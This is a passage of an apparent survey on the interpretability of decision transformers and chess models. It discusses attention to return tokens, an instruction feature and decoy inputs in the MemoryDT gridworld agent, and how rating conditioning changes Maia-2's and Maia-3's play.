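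Wang and colleagues accept that past rewards can help when the observations are incomplete or when similar-looking situations yield very different rewards. In those cases, they would add the reward to the observation instead of giving it a separate token. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, a follow-up from the same group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) support this exception, noting that a sudden change in reward can reveal an event that the observations miss. On simple walking and running tasks, they got the best results by adding each step's return after the transformer. On harder tasks with a robotic hand, mixing in the returns from the whole context before the transformer generally worked best.

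All of these scores measure how well an agent performs with a favourable target, not whether it would perform worse with a lower one. The Decoupled DT would still be convenient for circuit analysis, because changing the target can't affect its attention while the history stays the same. A researcher could therefore confine the search for the return's direct effect to γ, β and the small network after them.

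### Attention maps as evidence

In 2021, Chen and colleagues examined attention weights in the variant of their model that predicts returns. Attention was concentrated near the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to associate those events with reward.

In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) plotted first-layer attention in a decision transformer trained on the Hopper medium dataset, with 20 time steps of context. Attention spread over the whole history, but the columns for return tokens were fainter than the rest. Kim and colleagues considered the spread unsuitable because a simulated robot's next move should depend mostly on its current state. They then trained a version that learned its attention weights directly, as fixed numbers, instead of computing them from the tokens. These weights concentrated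 on recent tokens, and the agent performed much better.

Tanaka and colleagues used this method in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. They trained a decision transformer on the ant-medium-replay dataset, whose records of a four-legged robot cover a wide range of returns. They then averaged the first-layer attention from the latest observation token and found that most of it went to observation tokens and very little to return tokens. They reasoned that because attention weights add up to 1, heavy attention to observations leaves little for returns, so very little information about the requested return reaches the action.

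Their redesign, RADT, adds two operations dedicated to the return. An extra attention layer attends only to return tokens, and a separate operation scales and shifts each observation and action token according to the return at its time step. The paper's introduction reports that RADT reduced the error between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on robot control and 34.4% on Atari, but the results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%. The published tables fit the results section better. They show the average robot-control error falling from 19.5 to 10.8, or by 45%, on a scale where the targets run from 0 to 100. The introduction's figures appear to be the percentage of the error that remained.

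The improvement also varied a lot. On HalfCheetah medium, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. The Atari average depends heavily on Qbert, where the decision transformer's error was 184.1 with a standard error of 137.0. The reduction across the other three games is about 49%.

RADT's success doesn't establish that low attention was the problem. Tanaka and colleagues removed each route in turn, scaling the errors so that the original decision transformer's was 1.

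| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADT | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Without the return-only attention layer | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Without scaling and shifting | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Removing the scaling and shifting, which uses no attention weights, did more harm on all four tasks than removing the attention layer. The model seems to have needed a route for the requested return that it could not bypass, and this route didn't have to involve attention.

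### Can a token with little attention have a large effect?

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token, but the effect on the action also depends on what the head writes. For a single head, raising the return by ΔRTG changes the direct contribution to a preference direction d by approximately

A × ΔRTG × d · (W_O W_V v)

if the attention weight A stays the same and layer normalisation has little effect. Suppose A is only 0.05, but reading the return token contributes −20 at a low target and +20 at a high one. The head's contribution then changes by 0.05 × 40 = 2, enough to multiply the odds between two actions by 7.4. An observation token with the other 0.95 contributes nothing to this difference if its effect is the same at both targets.

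Small attention weights can also add up. In a context of 20 time steps, 20 return tokens with a weight of 0.01 each together receive a fifth of the attention, although every column looks faint on the attention map. In tasks where the return-to-go stays constant, these tokens all encode the same return.

The requested return can have an effect in a later layer even if no head in that layer attends to it. Suppose an earlier layer has moved the return to S9, and a head at S9 in a later layer divides its attention between S5 and S9. Reading S5 adds 2 to the preference for turning left, and reading S9 subtracts 2.

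| | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to S5 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Attention to S9 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Attention to all return tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Contribution from S5 and S9 | +1.56 | −1.56 |

Changing the target return reverses the head's contribution, even though the return tokens receive 2% of the attention in both cases. An attention map averaged over episodes at one target would show only that the return tokens receive little attention. Maps of the first layer, like those from Kim and Tanaka, can't show this effect because the observation token does not yet contain information about the return.

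A return can condition a trained agent through attention weights alone. In the follow-up to the Decoupled DT, Wang and colleagues built two attention modules in which the returns supply only the queries or only the keys. The values come from the observations, so the return affects only how the observations are weighted. The team reports that the standard arrangement, where the returns supply both keys and values, performed poorly, and that cross-attention generally gave the best scores on the robotic-hand tasks. These results don't show that ordinary decision transformers work this way.

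The model may also pay little attention to the return tokens because the return adds little to the prediction, as in the earlier example of the expert and the novice. Increasing attention to these tokens would not necessarily make the model follow the requested return.

### Interventions that would settle the question

The most basic test is to change every return token, keep the history fixed, and measure how much the action changes. Kim and colleagues came close to this on Hopper medium. They replaced the returns with zeros while the agent was running, and the decision transformer's performance fell only slightly. The same change reduced their own convolutional model's performance by more than 40%. This is better evidence than an attention map that the return had little influence on that decision transformer. However, a zero can act as a request for no reward, and an overall score can hide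 changes in individual actions. The result also covers only one dataset, recorded from a single mediocre agent.

The requested return can affect the action by changing the attention weights or the value vectors. To separate these effects, a researcher would run the model on the same history with target returns of 0 and 0.90, then repeat the run at 0 with the attention weights from the run at 0.90. Any change in the action from the original run at 0 must come from the weights. Repeating the run at 0 with its original weights but the value vectors from the run at 0.90 would measure the effect of the values. The two effects may not add up to the total effect of changing the target, because the weights multiply the values.

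Path patching could identify the route. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes the method, which starts from two nearly identical inputs, edits the output of one component (the sender), and recalculates the network only as far as another (the receiver). In MemoryDT, a researcher could send the changed return from R7 to A8 and then to S9, while keeping the old value on every direct route from a return token to S9. If the preferred turn changed, the indirect route would be sufficient for the return to affect the choice.

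Lawson and Qureshi, cited by Kim and colleagues, replaced the attention parameters learned for one simulated robot with those learned for another, and performance barely dropped. This suggests that the exact attention pattern matters little on such tasks, but they measured scores, not how the model responds to a target return. Bloom patched all the return tokens in one layout and listed path patching as future work. Wang and colleagues trained a new model with old returns masked, which doesn't show whether an existing model uses them. None of these studies separates the effect of the attention weights from the effect of what the heads write.

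## Finding a feature in the observation embeddings and testing it

Bloom's patching experiment in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* traced the instruction from S5 to S9 but did not show how MemoryDT represents it. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, October 2023) examined that by studying the observation embeddings, which are computed before any attention head or MLP acts. Since each object has a separate learned vector at each position, any similarity between the vectors for a key at (2, 6) and a key at (0, 5) must come from training.

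### What the embedding can and cannot contain

The correct turn is the exclusive or of the instruction and the target layout, so no linear readout of the starting view can produce it. Replacing a key instruction with a ball changes the embedding by the same vector in both layouts, but it has to change the turn from left to right in one layout and from right to left in the other. The embedding can therefore contain the instruction and the layout, but not the correct turn. Let i be 1 when the instruction is a key and −1 when it is a ball, and let t be 1 when the key target is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The agent should turn left when i × t is 1 and right when it is −1. A nonlinear part of the network has to compute something like this product. If a direction in the embedding represents i, reversing it should reverse the turn in both layouts.

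### Sorting the embeddings

Bloom and Bailey first compared the lengths of the embedding vectors. Each vector started with a length of about 0.32, and training applied no weight decay to them, so a vector that training rarely changed kept roughly its original length. Vectors for keys, balls and the colour green were among the longest. The long vector for a ball at (2, 6) was expected, because the instruction appears there at the start. The one for a ball at (0, 6) was more surprising, since a ball appears there only if the agent has moved one.

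They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of key and ball vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. A clustering algorithm reordered the grid of similarities to put similar vectors next to each other.

A key and a ball at the same position tended to have opposite vectors. Objects that appear together, such as a key at (1, 2) and a ball at (5, 2), which make up one of the two target layouts seen from the start, tended to have similar vectors. But the keys at (0, 5), (2, 6) and (4, 2) also formed a cluster, although the task has only one instruction, which can occupy only one position at a time.

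Bloom and Bailey explained this cluster by working out when the agent would see an object at each position. The instruction's position in the view changes as the agent walks and turns.

| Agent's movement from the start | Position of the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) |
| Two steps forward, then a left turn | (1, 5) |
| Three steps forward, then a left turn | (0, 5) |
| Three steps forward, then a half turn | (4, 3) |
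| Four steps forward, then a half turn | (4, 2) |

The clustered vectors all represent the instruction, seen from different places. Two other groups represent the targets seen from the start, at (1, 2) and (5, 2), and from the end of the hallway, at (1, 6) and (5, 6). Bloom and Bailey warn that this grouping method would probably fail in a language model, where only the strongest feature in each vector might determine its neighbours.

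### The instruction feature

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA on the whole embedding space had not been informative, so Bloom and Bailey applied it to only the embeddings for keys and balls at (2, 6), (0, 5), (4, 2) and (4, 3). These make eight vectors, although the post mentions six at one point.

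The first component explained 60% of the variance and the first two explained 85.12%. This is partly because the key and ball vectors point in opposite directions. If each key vector were exactly opposite to the ball vector at the same position, the eight vectors would lie in four dimensions. The first component would then explain at least 25% of the variance and the first two at least 50%, regardless of how the four positions were related. The measured figures are well above these minimums, so the vectors for different positions also share directions.

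The first component separates keys from balls at all four positions, which makes it a candidate for i, the instruction. To see where else it occurs, Bloom and Bailey took its dot product with the vector for a key at each of the 49 positions. They plotted the results on the agent's view, in what they call a feature map, and did the same for balls. The component appeared with varying strength at many positions where the instruction might be seen, usually with similar size and opposite sign for keys and balls. Bloom and Bailey had selected the group because its members were similar, so they were likely to find a shared direction. The case for the feature therefore depends mostly on the causal tests.

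A simple calculation suggests why a key and a ball end up with opposite vectors. Write the two vectors for (2, 6) as m + d and m − d, where m is the part they share. The starting view always contains one of the two objects, so the network adds m in every episode, and m can't help it tell the instructions apart. Only d can, which gives training a reason to lengthen d. If m and d are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

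(|m|² − |d|²) / (|m|² + |d|²)

and it approaches −1 as d grows. Bloom and Bailey have a similar explanation, in which training pushes apart the vectors of objects that exclude each other and call for opposite actions.

They also ask why the vectors aren't closer to exact opposites, and suggest that the model may need more training. The vectors could also still contain some of their random starting values. Two random vectors of length 0.32 in 256 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so m and d would each start with a length of about 0.23. If training lengthened d to 0.9 and left m unchanged, the cosine similarity would be −0.88. Without weight decay, nothing would automatically shrink m.

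The second component is harder to interpret. It distinguishes between the instruction seen from the start and the instruction seen when looking back, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. The vectors for (4, 3) are close to zero on this component, although the agent sees the instruction there from almost the same place as at (4, 2). The vectors for keys and balls at (3, 4), where a target stands once the agent has turned towards it at the split, are not close to zero. The component may therefore mix information about the instruction and the targets. Bloom and Bailey suspect that PCA failed here because its components must be at right angles, while the network's features need not be.

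### The target features

The eight target vectors formed two clusters, each made of two nearly opposite pairs. Their first two components explained 83.69% of the variance. The first component represents the target layout as seen from the start. It also appears weakly at (1, 3) and (1, 4), the left target's positions after one and two steps forward. The second component represents the layout as seen from the end of the hallway. The post gives its positions as (1, 2) and (5, 2), the same as for the first component. But four steps forward move the targets to (1, 6) and (5, 6), and the post lists those positions for that group elsewhere.

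The instruction has one direction that covers several viewpoints, but the target layout has a separate direction for each of two viewpoints. Bloom and Bailey saw only a faint sign of a general target feature and thought longer training might produce one. They relate the difference to two kinds of superposition, in which features share dimensions. In isotropic superposition, features spread as far apart as possible, as the target vectors roughly do. In anisotropic superposition, related features cluster together, as the instruction vectors do. A shortage of dimensions alone doesn't explain the clustering, because all 98 key and ball vectors could be at right angles to one another in 256 dimensions.

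### Adding decoy objects

If later parts of the network get the instruction only through its direction in the embedding, then adding other objects that move the embedding equally far in that direction should affect those parts in the same way as changing the instruction. Bloom and Bailey predicted that when the instruction was a key, adding balls to the starting view at (0, 5) and (4, 2) would make the network act as if the instruction were a ball. Such a view never occurred in training.

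They tested this at the point where the agent has walked four steps forward and is about to turn. They edited only the starting view and added only the vector for the object type, without a colour. They ran each of the four versions of the task with target returns of 0.892 and 0, which gave eight cases. They scored each edit with the measure from Bloom's patching experiment, scaled here so that the original view scores 0 and a view with the real instruction replaced scores 1.

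The next table shows the feature's predictions for a key instruction with a strength of 1, assuming every object has the same strength along the direction and the network responds linearly.

| Edit to the starting view | Total strength | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 (by definition) |
| Replace the key with a ball | −1 | 1 | 1 (by definition) |
| Add one ball | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 | about half in roughly half the cases, near 0 in some others |
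| Add two balls | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 | mostly 0.80 to 0.90, at best 0.92 |

The post gives the second decoy's position as (2, 4) in its list of edits but as (4, 2) in the prediction and the results. The geometry supports (4, 2), because the instruction appears there when the agent looks back from the end of the hallway and never appears at (2, 4) from the starting square or the hallway.

Two decoys did not produce a full reversal, partly because they were weaker than the real instruction. Bloom and Bailey measured each edited embedding along the instruction direction and found that two decoys moved the embedding less than replacing the instruction did. If the response were linear, decoys with 85% of the instruction's strength would score 0.85.

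The single decoys don't fit the linear prediction. When the instruction was a ball, the ball target was on the left and the requested return was 0, adding a key at (0, 5) scored 0.43 but adding one at (4, 2) scored only 0.03. A small difference in strength could cause this if the network responds abruptly near some threshold, and in some cases the measured response looked S-shaped. If this is the explanation, the stronger of the two decoys should never have the smaller effect within a case. If it sometimes does, the decoys must also affect the network in some other way.

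A high score also does not guarantee a different turn. At a target of 0.892, with the key target on the left, reversing the instruction feature did not reverse MemoryDT's preference. This is probably the layout in which MemoryDT looks back before choosing. In Bloom's patching experiment, the model preferred turning right in that layout under both instructions, very slightly with a key and strongly with a ball. A decoy edit with a score of 0.85 would look like a successful reversal, but it would only move the model most of the way from the weak preference for right to the strong one.

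MemoryDT therefore doesn't fully compute exclusive or at the split, but the look-back can still lead it to the correct object. Once the agent has turned around, the key target is on its right, so the rule for a key instruction gives the agent's next move, a right turn.

### Changing the direction itself

Decoys change the embedding in many directions at once, so Bloom and Bailey also changed the instruction feature directly. If u is a vector of length 1 along the feature and O is the embedding, an intervention of this kind is

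O + (c − u · O) × u

which sets the strength of the feature to c and leaves everything at right angles to u alone. Bloom and Bailey plotted the left-minus-right logit difference against the strength of the feature. The curves closely resembled those from the decoy experiment, and they concluded that the instruction feature entirely explained the decoys' effects.

The experiment is good evidence that changing this direction is enough to change the turn. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to push the preference left in one target layout and right in the other, as the exclusive or requires. The claim that the decoys act "entirely" through this direction needs another test, adding the decoys and then restoring the feature to its original strength. If the instruction direction is the only route, the decoys' effect should disappear. The published experiments don't include this test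 or a comparison with random directions of the same size.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game with players X and O. The steering direction was the average internal state when O was to move minus the average when X was to move. Adding it at any of six layers, at any strength tested, never switched the output from one player's moves to the other's. Very large random changes did disrupt the output, so the intervention was reaching the computation. A network's internal states can therefore differ between two kinds of input without that difference controlling its output.

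Intervention strength can also change what a feature seems to do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends testing features at many strengths, alone and together, and against matched random directions. In two language models, steering a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself produced a different style of writing. Bloom and Bailey varied the strength and saw that the response was S-shaped in some cases and nearly linear in others.

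How a direction is found also affects how well editing it works. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) edited the position features of a model that navigates a street network, subtracting the feature for the current intersection, adding the one for another, and checking whether the next move suited the new intersection. This worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of 4,202 intersections, and in more than half the scenes for 94.0%. These directions came from differences between average activations. Directions from trained probes succeeded at most 59.0% of the time. Bloom and Bailey tested one PCA direction in eight cases, all with the same four steps forward.

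They repeated the decoy experiment on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant with a different kind of MLP. Two decoys came closer to a full reversal than in MemoryDT and sometimes exceeded it, while single decoys again had uneven effects. The feature therefore isn't unique to one set of weights. Both models were trained on the same data, though, so the result doesn't show whether other data would produce the same feature.

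Some researchers have argued that networks that are easier to interpret are also harder to fool. Bloom and Bailey consider MemoryDT weak evidence against this. Its method of detecting the instruction is easy to describe and works on normal observations, but fails when someone adds objects that never appear together in training. To resist these decoys, a network would have to check where the agent was when it saw each object, which would probably require a more complicated circuit.

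### Why the circuit is still missing

The experiments connect the starting view to the turn but treat everything in between as a black box, as Bloom wrote in a comment on the post. A description of the circuit would have to specify which heads carry the instruction feature from S5 to S9, whether the target layout comes from the starting view or the latest one, and which components combine the two. It would also have to explain how a requested return of 0 reverses the turn.

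The combination itself could be very simple. If ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, then

i × t = ReLU(i + t) + ReLU(−i − t) − 1

for all four combinations of instruction and layout. When both are 1, for example, the terms are 2, 0 and −1, which add up to 1. Two neurons would be enough, one active when i and t are both 1 and the other when both are −1. MemoryDT uses a smoother function than ReLU, and it may combine the facts in its attention heads instead, but a circuit hypothesis could be as specific as this. A researcher would then look for neurons with these inputs and ablate them separately. Bloom and Bailey thought the different shapes of the response curves might point to different mechanisms in different cases.

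They planned to trace the circuits and explain the exception to the exclusive or, but seem never to have published that work. In a later grant report on the funding platform Manifund, Bloom wrote that several attempts to find circuits before the October post had given negative results. He attributed this partly to processing spread over many components and partly to mistaken expectations about superposition. He then moved to working on sparse autoencoders for language models. Bailey's *Research* page lists *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* but no later study of the model.

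Before that move, Bloom worked with Matthew Watkins on *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, which applied similar ideas to a language model. They found linear directions for the letters in a word and edited them. When they deleted a letter from a word's embedding, the model predicted later letters of the same word. Bloom concluded that identifying a concept in a network doesn't tell a researcher what changing it will do.

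The later paper *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* compares the lengths, covariance and orthogonality of embeddings in models trained with added exploration incentives. This analysis resembles the first steps of the MemoryDT study, but it describes the geometry of the embeddings without identifying the computation that uses it.

The step from features to circuits has also been difficult in board games. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a transformer that predicts legal moves on a 6 × 6 board. Simple rules about the game described 58.1% of the features in the first layer's MLP almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in the last layer's. Six interventions supported the claim that the network uses such features, but Zhang still considers complete circuit tracing in this model an open challenge,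 because a circuit made of uninterpretable features is itself uninterpretable. MemoryDT's instruction feature is at the beginning of its network, the part that was easiest to interpret in Zhang's model.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* comes closer to identifying a circuit for memory tasks. It extracts small subnetworks that are enough to store memories and act on them. But DreamerV3 is a recurrent agent that learns by trial and error, so the result doesn't provide the circuit-level explanation that MemoryDT still lacks.

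Transformers can also solve the Memory task without fetching the instruction from an old observation. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) includes recordings of an agent with a context of five tokens and no mechanism for retrieving older ones. It waits for a different number of steps depending on which object it saw, then uses the time step to determine where to go. With a context of three tokens and no information about time or position, it takes a different path for each object instead, so its most recent observations identify the object. A circuit for MemoryDT would therefore explain one solution to the task, and a researcher studying another agent would need to check how that agent remembers the instruction before looking for the same feature.

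## Separating what a skill-conditioned model knows from how it plays

When its user requests a return of 0, MemoryDT usually walks to the wrong object. It could hardly do this without information about which object is right. Another agent might play badly because the request makes it lose information that good play needs. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in chess models that imitate people of different strengths. A player's Elo rating rises when they win and falls when they lose, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% of the points. Engines such as Stockfish play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to judge each move.

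A chess model can infer a player's skill from the moves so far, or it can receive the rating as an input, much as a decision transformer receives the return-to-go.

### Skill inferred from the moves so far

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The smaller had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. Each model learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. This is behaviour cloning conditioned on a long history of moves. Strong and weak players tend to choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill from that history improves the predictions.

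To find such an estimate, Karvonen trained linear probes to predict the white player's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The probes' average error was 150 rating points, compared with only 215 for probes on a network with random weights, because most of the players had similar ratings. Karvonen then trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. These were right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 70% for random networks. A random network's activations still contain some information about the text of a game, so only the improvement of about 20 percentage points is evidence that training produced an estimate of skill.

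Karvonen then changed the estimate. The skill vector v is the average activation in 2,000 high-skill games minus the average in 2,000 low-skill games, and the intervention replaces an activation x with

x + α × v

A positive α should make the model play like a stronger player, and a negative α like a weaker one. Karvonen applied the vector at every character and in several layers, for example layers 11 to 15 of the larger model. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games started from the normal position and others from a position reached by 20 random moves. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

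| Model and board | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped most after a random start. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, so a good predictor of human moves should continue the game badly. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, which fits this explanation, although Karvonen had trained it on ordinary games, which random openings don't resemble. Imitating weak players probably doesn't explain the whole drop in win rate. Even with the vector added, the larger model's win rate was 29 percentage points lower from a random start than from a normal one, perhaps because the positions were unfamiliar.

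The gains are better evidence than the losses, because almost any large disturbance can make a model play worse. Karvonen kept the rate of legal moves above 98%, which rules out severe damage, but did not report a comparison with random vectors. Karvonen also built a skill vector from the probe's weights and writes that the one based on averages worked better in every test. The published win rates support this only for raising skill. Subtracting the probe's vector lowered the larger model's win rate to 7.9%, below the 11.9% in the table for the vector based on averages.

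### Skill given as a rating

Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), reads the moves of the game in order, after two tokens that represent the players' ratings. Each token blends a learned "weak" vector with a learned "strong" one, so a player rated 1750, halfway between 500 and 3000, gets equal parts of each.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) presents a model trained on 169 million games to predict a person's move from the current board and the two players' ratings, without the game history. The model therefore resembles a decision transformer with a context of one time step and a rating in place of the return-to-go. Its tokens are different, though, because a convolutional network turns the board into eight feature maps, each covering all 64 squares, and each map becomes one token for a two-layer transformer.

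Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each. The model joins the two players' vectors, multiplies them by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the queries of every attention head. If q_i is the query from token i, k_j is the key of token j, and s is the vector that comes from the ratings, the attention score becomes

(q_i + s) · k_j = q_i · k_j + s · k_j

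The head divides this score by 8 (the square root of its width, 64) before the softmax. The ratings therefore multiply the weight on token j by exp(s · k_j / 8), and the head then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a token divides its attention equally between two feature maps. If a high rating makes s · k equal to 8 for the first map and 0 for the second, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27.

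Tang and colleagues put the ratings in the queries because they wanted players of different strengths to attend to different features of the same position. In the first layer, the keys and values come only from the board, so the ratings can act only by changing the attention weights. In a decision transformer, the return-to-go can also supply attention values. When Tang and colleagues removed this attention module and passed the rating vectors straight to the output layers, the average accuracy of a version trained on less data fell from 52.74% to 51.75%.

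Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicted a suboptimal move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating.

### Are the concepts still there at low ratings?

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used positions of this kind in *Playing Dumb* to compare two explanations of Maia-2's weak play. One is that a low rating makes the network represent relevant chess concepts less consistently. The other is that the network still represents them but uses them differently when it selects a move. They gave both players the same rating and varied it while keeping the board and the weights fixed.

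They collected 1,147,280 positions where the predicted move switches from a blunder at the lowest rating to Stockfish's best move at a higher one, and stays there as the rating rises further. A blunder here is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which from an even position is like losing a little more than a pawn.

The 172 concepts are yes-or-no facts that a program can compute from the board. Of these, 128 are about whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders, with 64 for each side. The others include pins, forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and whether a player can capture the enemy queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated prediction dealt with at least one of these facts that the low-rated prediction did not.

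Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of 172 concepts, 2 layers and 11 rating categories, or 3,784 probes in total. Half of the examples for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first layer and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

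To test whether each rating needed its own probe, the researchers also applied every probe to the activations at the other ratings. Average accuracy was 95.6% after the first layer and 95.4% after the second. The worst result was 92.8%, after the second layer, for probes trained at the highest rating and applied at the lowest. The rating therefore changes the representation slightly, but one linear readout works almost as well at every level. These results count against the first hypothesis, at least for the concepts tested.

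### Recovering better moves

To test the second hypothesis, Jiao and colleagues looked for small changes that would make the model play well at low ratings. They first retrained only the output layer, which maps the final 1,024 activations linearly to the move logits and contains 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so retraining could not have added chess knowledge to its activations.

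Their other method was to amplify features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the second layer's MLP. For each concept, they selected the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. They multiplied these features by between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations, and let the model choose a move. As a control, they did the same with randomly selected features. The table gives the percentage of best moves on positions kept out of training.

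| Rating | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The original 14.4% is low partly because of how the researchers chose the positions. The first row combines two rating categories, and the lower one scores 0 by construction.

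At the ratings where the original model had chosen a wrong move, retraining the output layer also reduced the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%, while amplifying concept features reduced it to 32.1%. Probe accuracy changed by only 0.86 points after the amplification, so Jiao and colleagues conclude that it changed how the model used the concepts but barely affected how it encoded them.

The new output layers still reached 80.0% accuracy below 1200 when retrained on activations from the highest rating alone, so they had not simply learned to fit the low-rated activations. Nor did they improve play in general. On positions selected for other concepts, they did worse on average than the original from 1200 upwards.

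### What the tests leave open

The retrained output layers show that a linear map can recover better moves from the low-rated activations. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show where the original model adapts to the rating. It can't adapt in the original output layer, because that layer has the same weights at every rating and receives no rating input. If the layer selects a blunder at one rating and the best move at another, its input must have changed.

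A hypothetical example shows how this is consistent with stable probes. Suppose a piece is under attack, activation k represents the threat, and activation s depends on the rating. The output layer computes the logit for saving the piece minus the logit for taking a pawn elsewhere.

| | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, k | 1 | 1 |
| Rating-dependent activation, s | −2 | 2 |
| Original output layer, k + s | −1 | 3 |
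| Retrained output layer, 4k + s | 2 | 6 |

A probe for k works equally well at both ratings. The retrained layer saves the piece at both ratings by giving k more weight, but the original difference in behaviour between the ratings comes from s, which an earlier part of the network computes.

Jiao and colleagues' choice of positions may also have made recovery easier. For each concept, they kept only positions where the best move deals with the concept and the low-rated blunder does not. An output layer trained on threats to a piece on one square could therefore learn to favour moves that save the piece there. It would still need information from the activations to pick the right move, but less than if saving the piece were sometimes a mistake. A layer that learned this rule would also do badly on other concepts, so poor performance on them doesn't rule out this explanation. Testing the retrained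 layers on positions where a player should ignore the threat would help check it.

High probe accuracy also has limits. The convolutional network processes the board before the ratings enter, and its output stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so any concept it has computed should be easy to read at every rating. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the network represents a concept. Suppose that at a high rating an activation is 2 when a threat is present and −2 when it is absent, and that at a low rating the values are 1 and −1. A probe that checks the sign is perfect at both ratings, although the threat's effect on the move logits is half as large at the low rating. It is then partly a matter of definition whether the rating changed how the network encodes the threat or how it uses that encoding.

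Tang and colleagues had already found concepts that do vary with the rating. Using probes after the skill-aware attention, they could decode Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher ratings. They could decode whether a player had two bishops, or could capture the enemy queen, about equally well at every rating. The later set of 172 concepts includes the two bishops and the queen capture but no overall evaluation, so the first hypothesis may still be right about judgements of who is winning. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves and long-term judgement to future work.

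A probe can easily detect a concept that has little influence on the model's move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports an example in a larger chess transformer, where a linear probe reliably detected pinned pieces. Patching along the pin direction changed the model's estimated chance of winning but rarely changed its recommended move. Patching at the same strength along a control direction had a larger effect. The control direction represented a broader concept, a line between a king and an attacking piece.

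Amplifying features in Maia-2 changed the chosen move, which is better evidence than the probes that the model uses those features. However, the random control may have been too weak. Most sparse autoencoder features are zero in any given position, so multiplying randomly chosen ones by 20 would leave most of them unchanged. A fairer control would amplify random features that are active in the same position, and change the activations by as much as the original amplification did.

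Jiao and colleagues say their results primarily support the second hypothesis but don't establish it as the only mechanism. There is strong evidence that Maia-2 retains simple facts about the board at low ratings, but weaker evidence that a change in how it uses them explains most of its bad moves.

### Where the rating changes the computation

Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, has more layers, which makes it easier to see how deep in the network the rating takes effect. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model, which uses one token per square and attaches both players' rating vectors to every token at the input. Its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test.

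Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ablated each of the 128 attention heads in a version with eight layers, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For each move, Litman calculated the average depth of the heads that affected it:

sum of (layer × change in the move's logit) / sum of (change in the move's logit)

The sums include all the heads and use the absolute value of each change. If ablating heads changes a logit by 3 in layer 2 and by 1 in layer 6, the average depth is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. If the change in layer 6 grows to 3, the average becomes 4.

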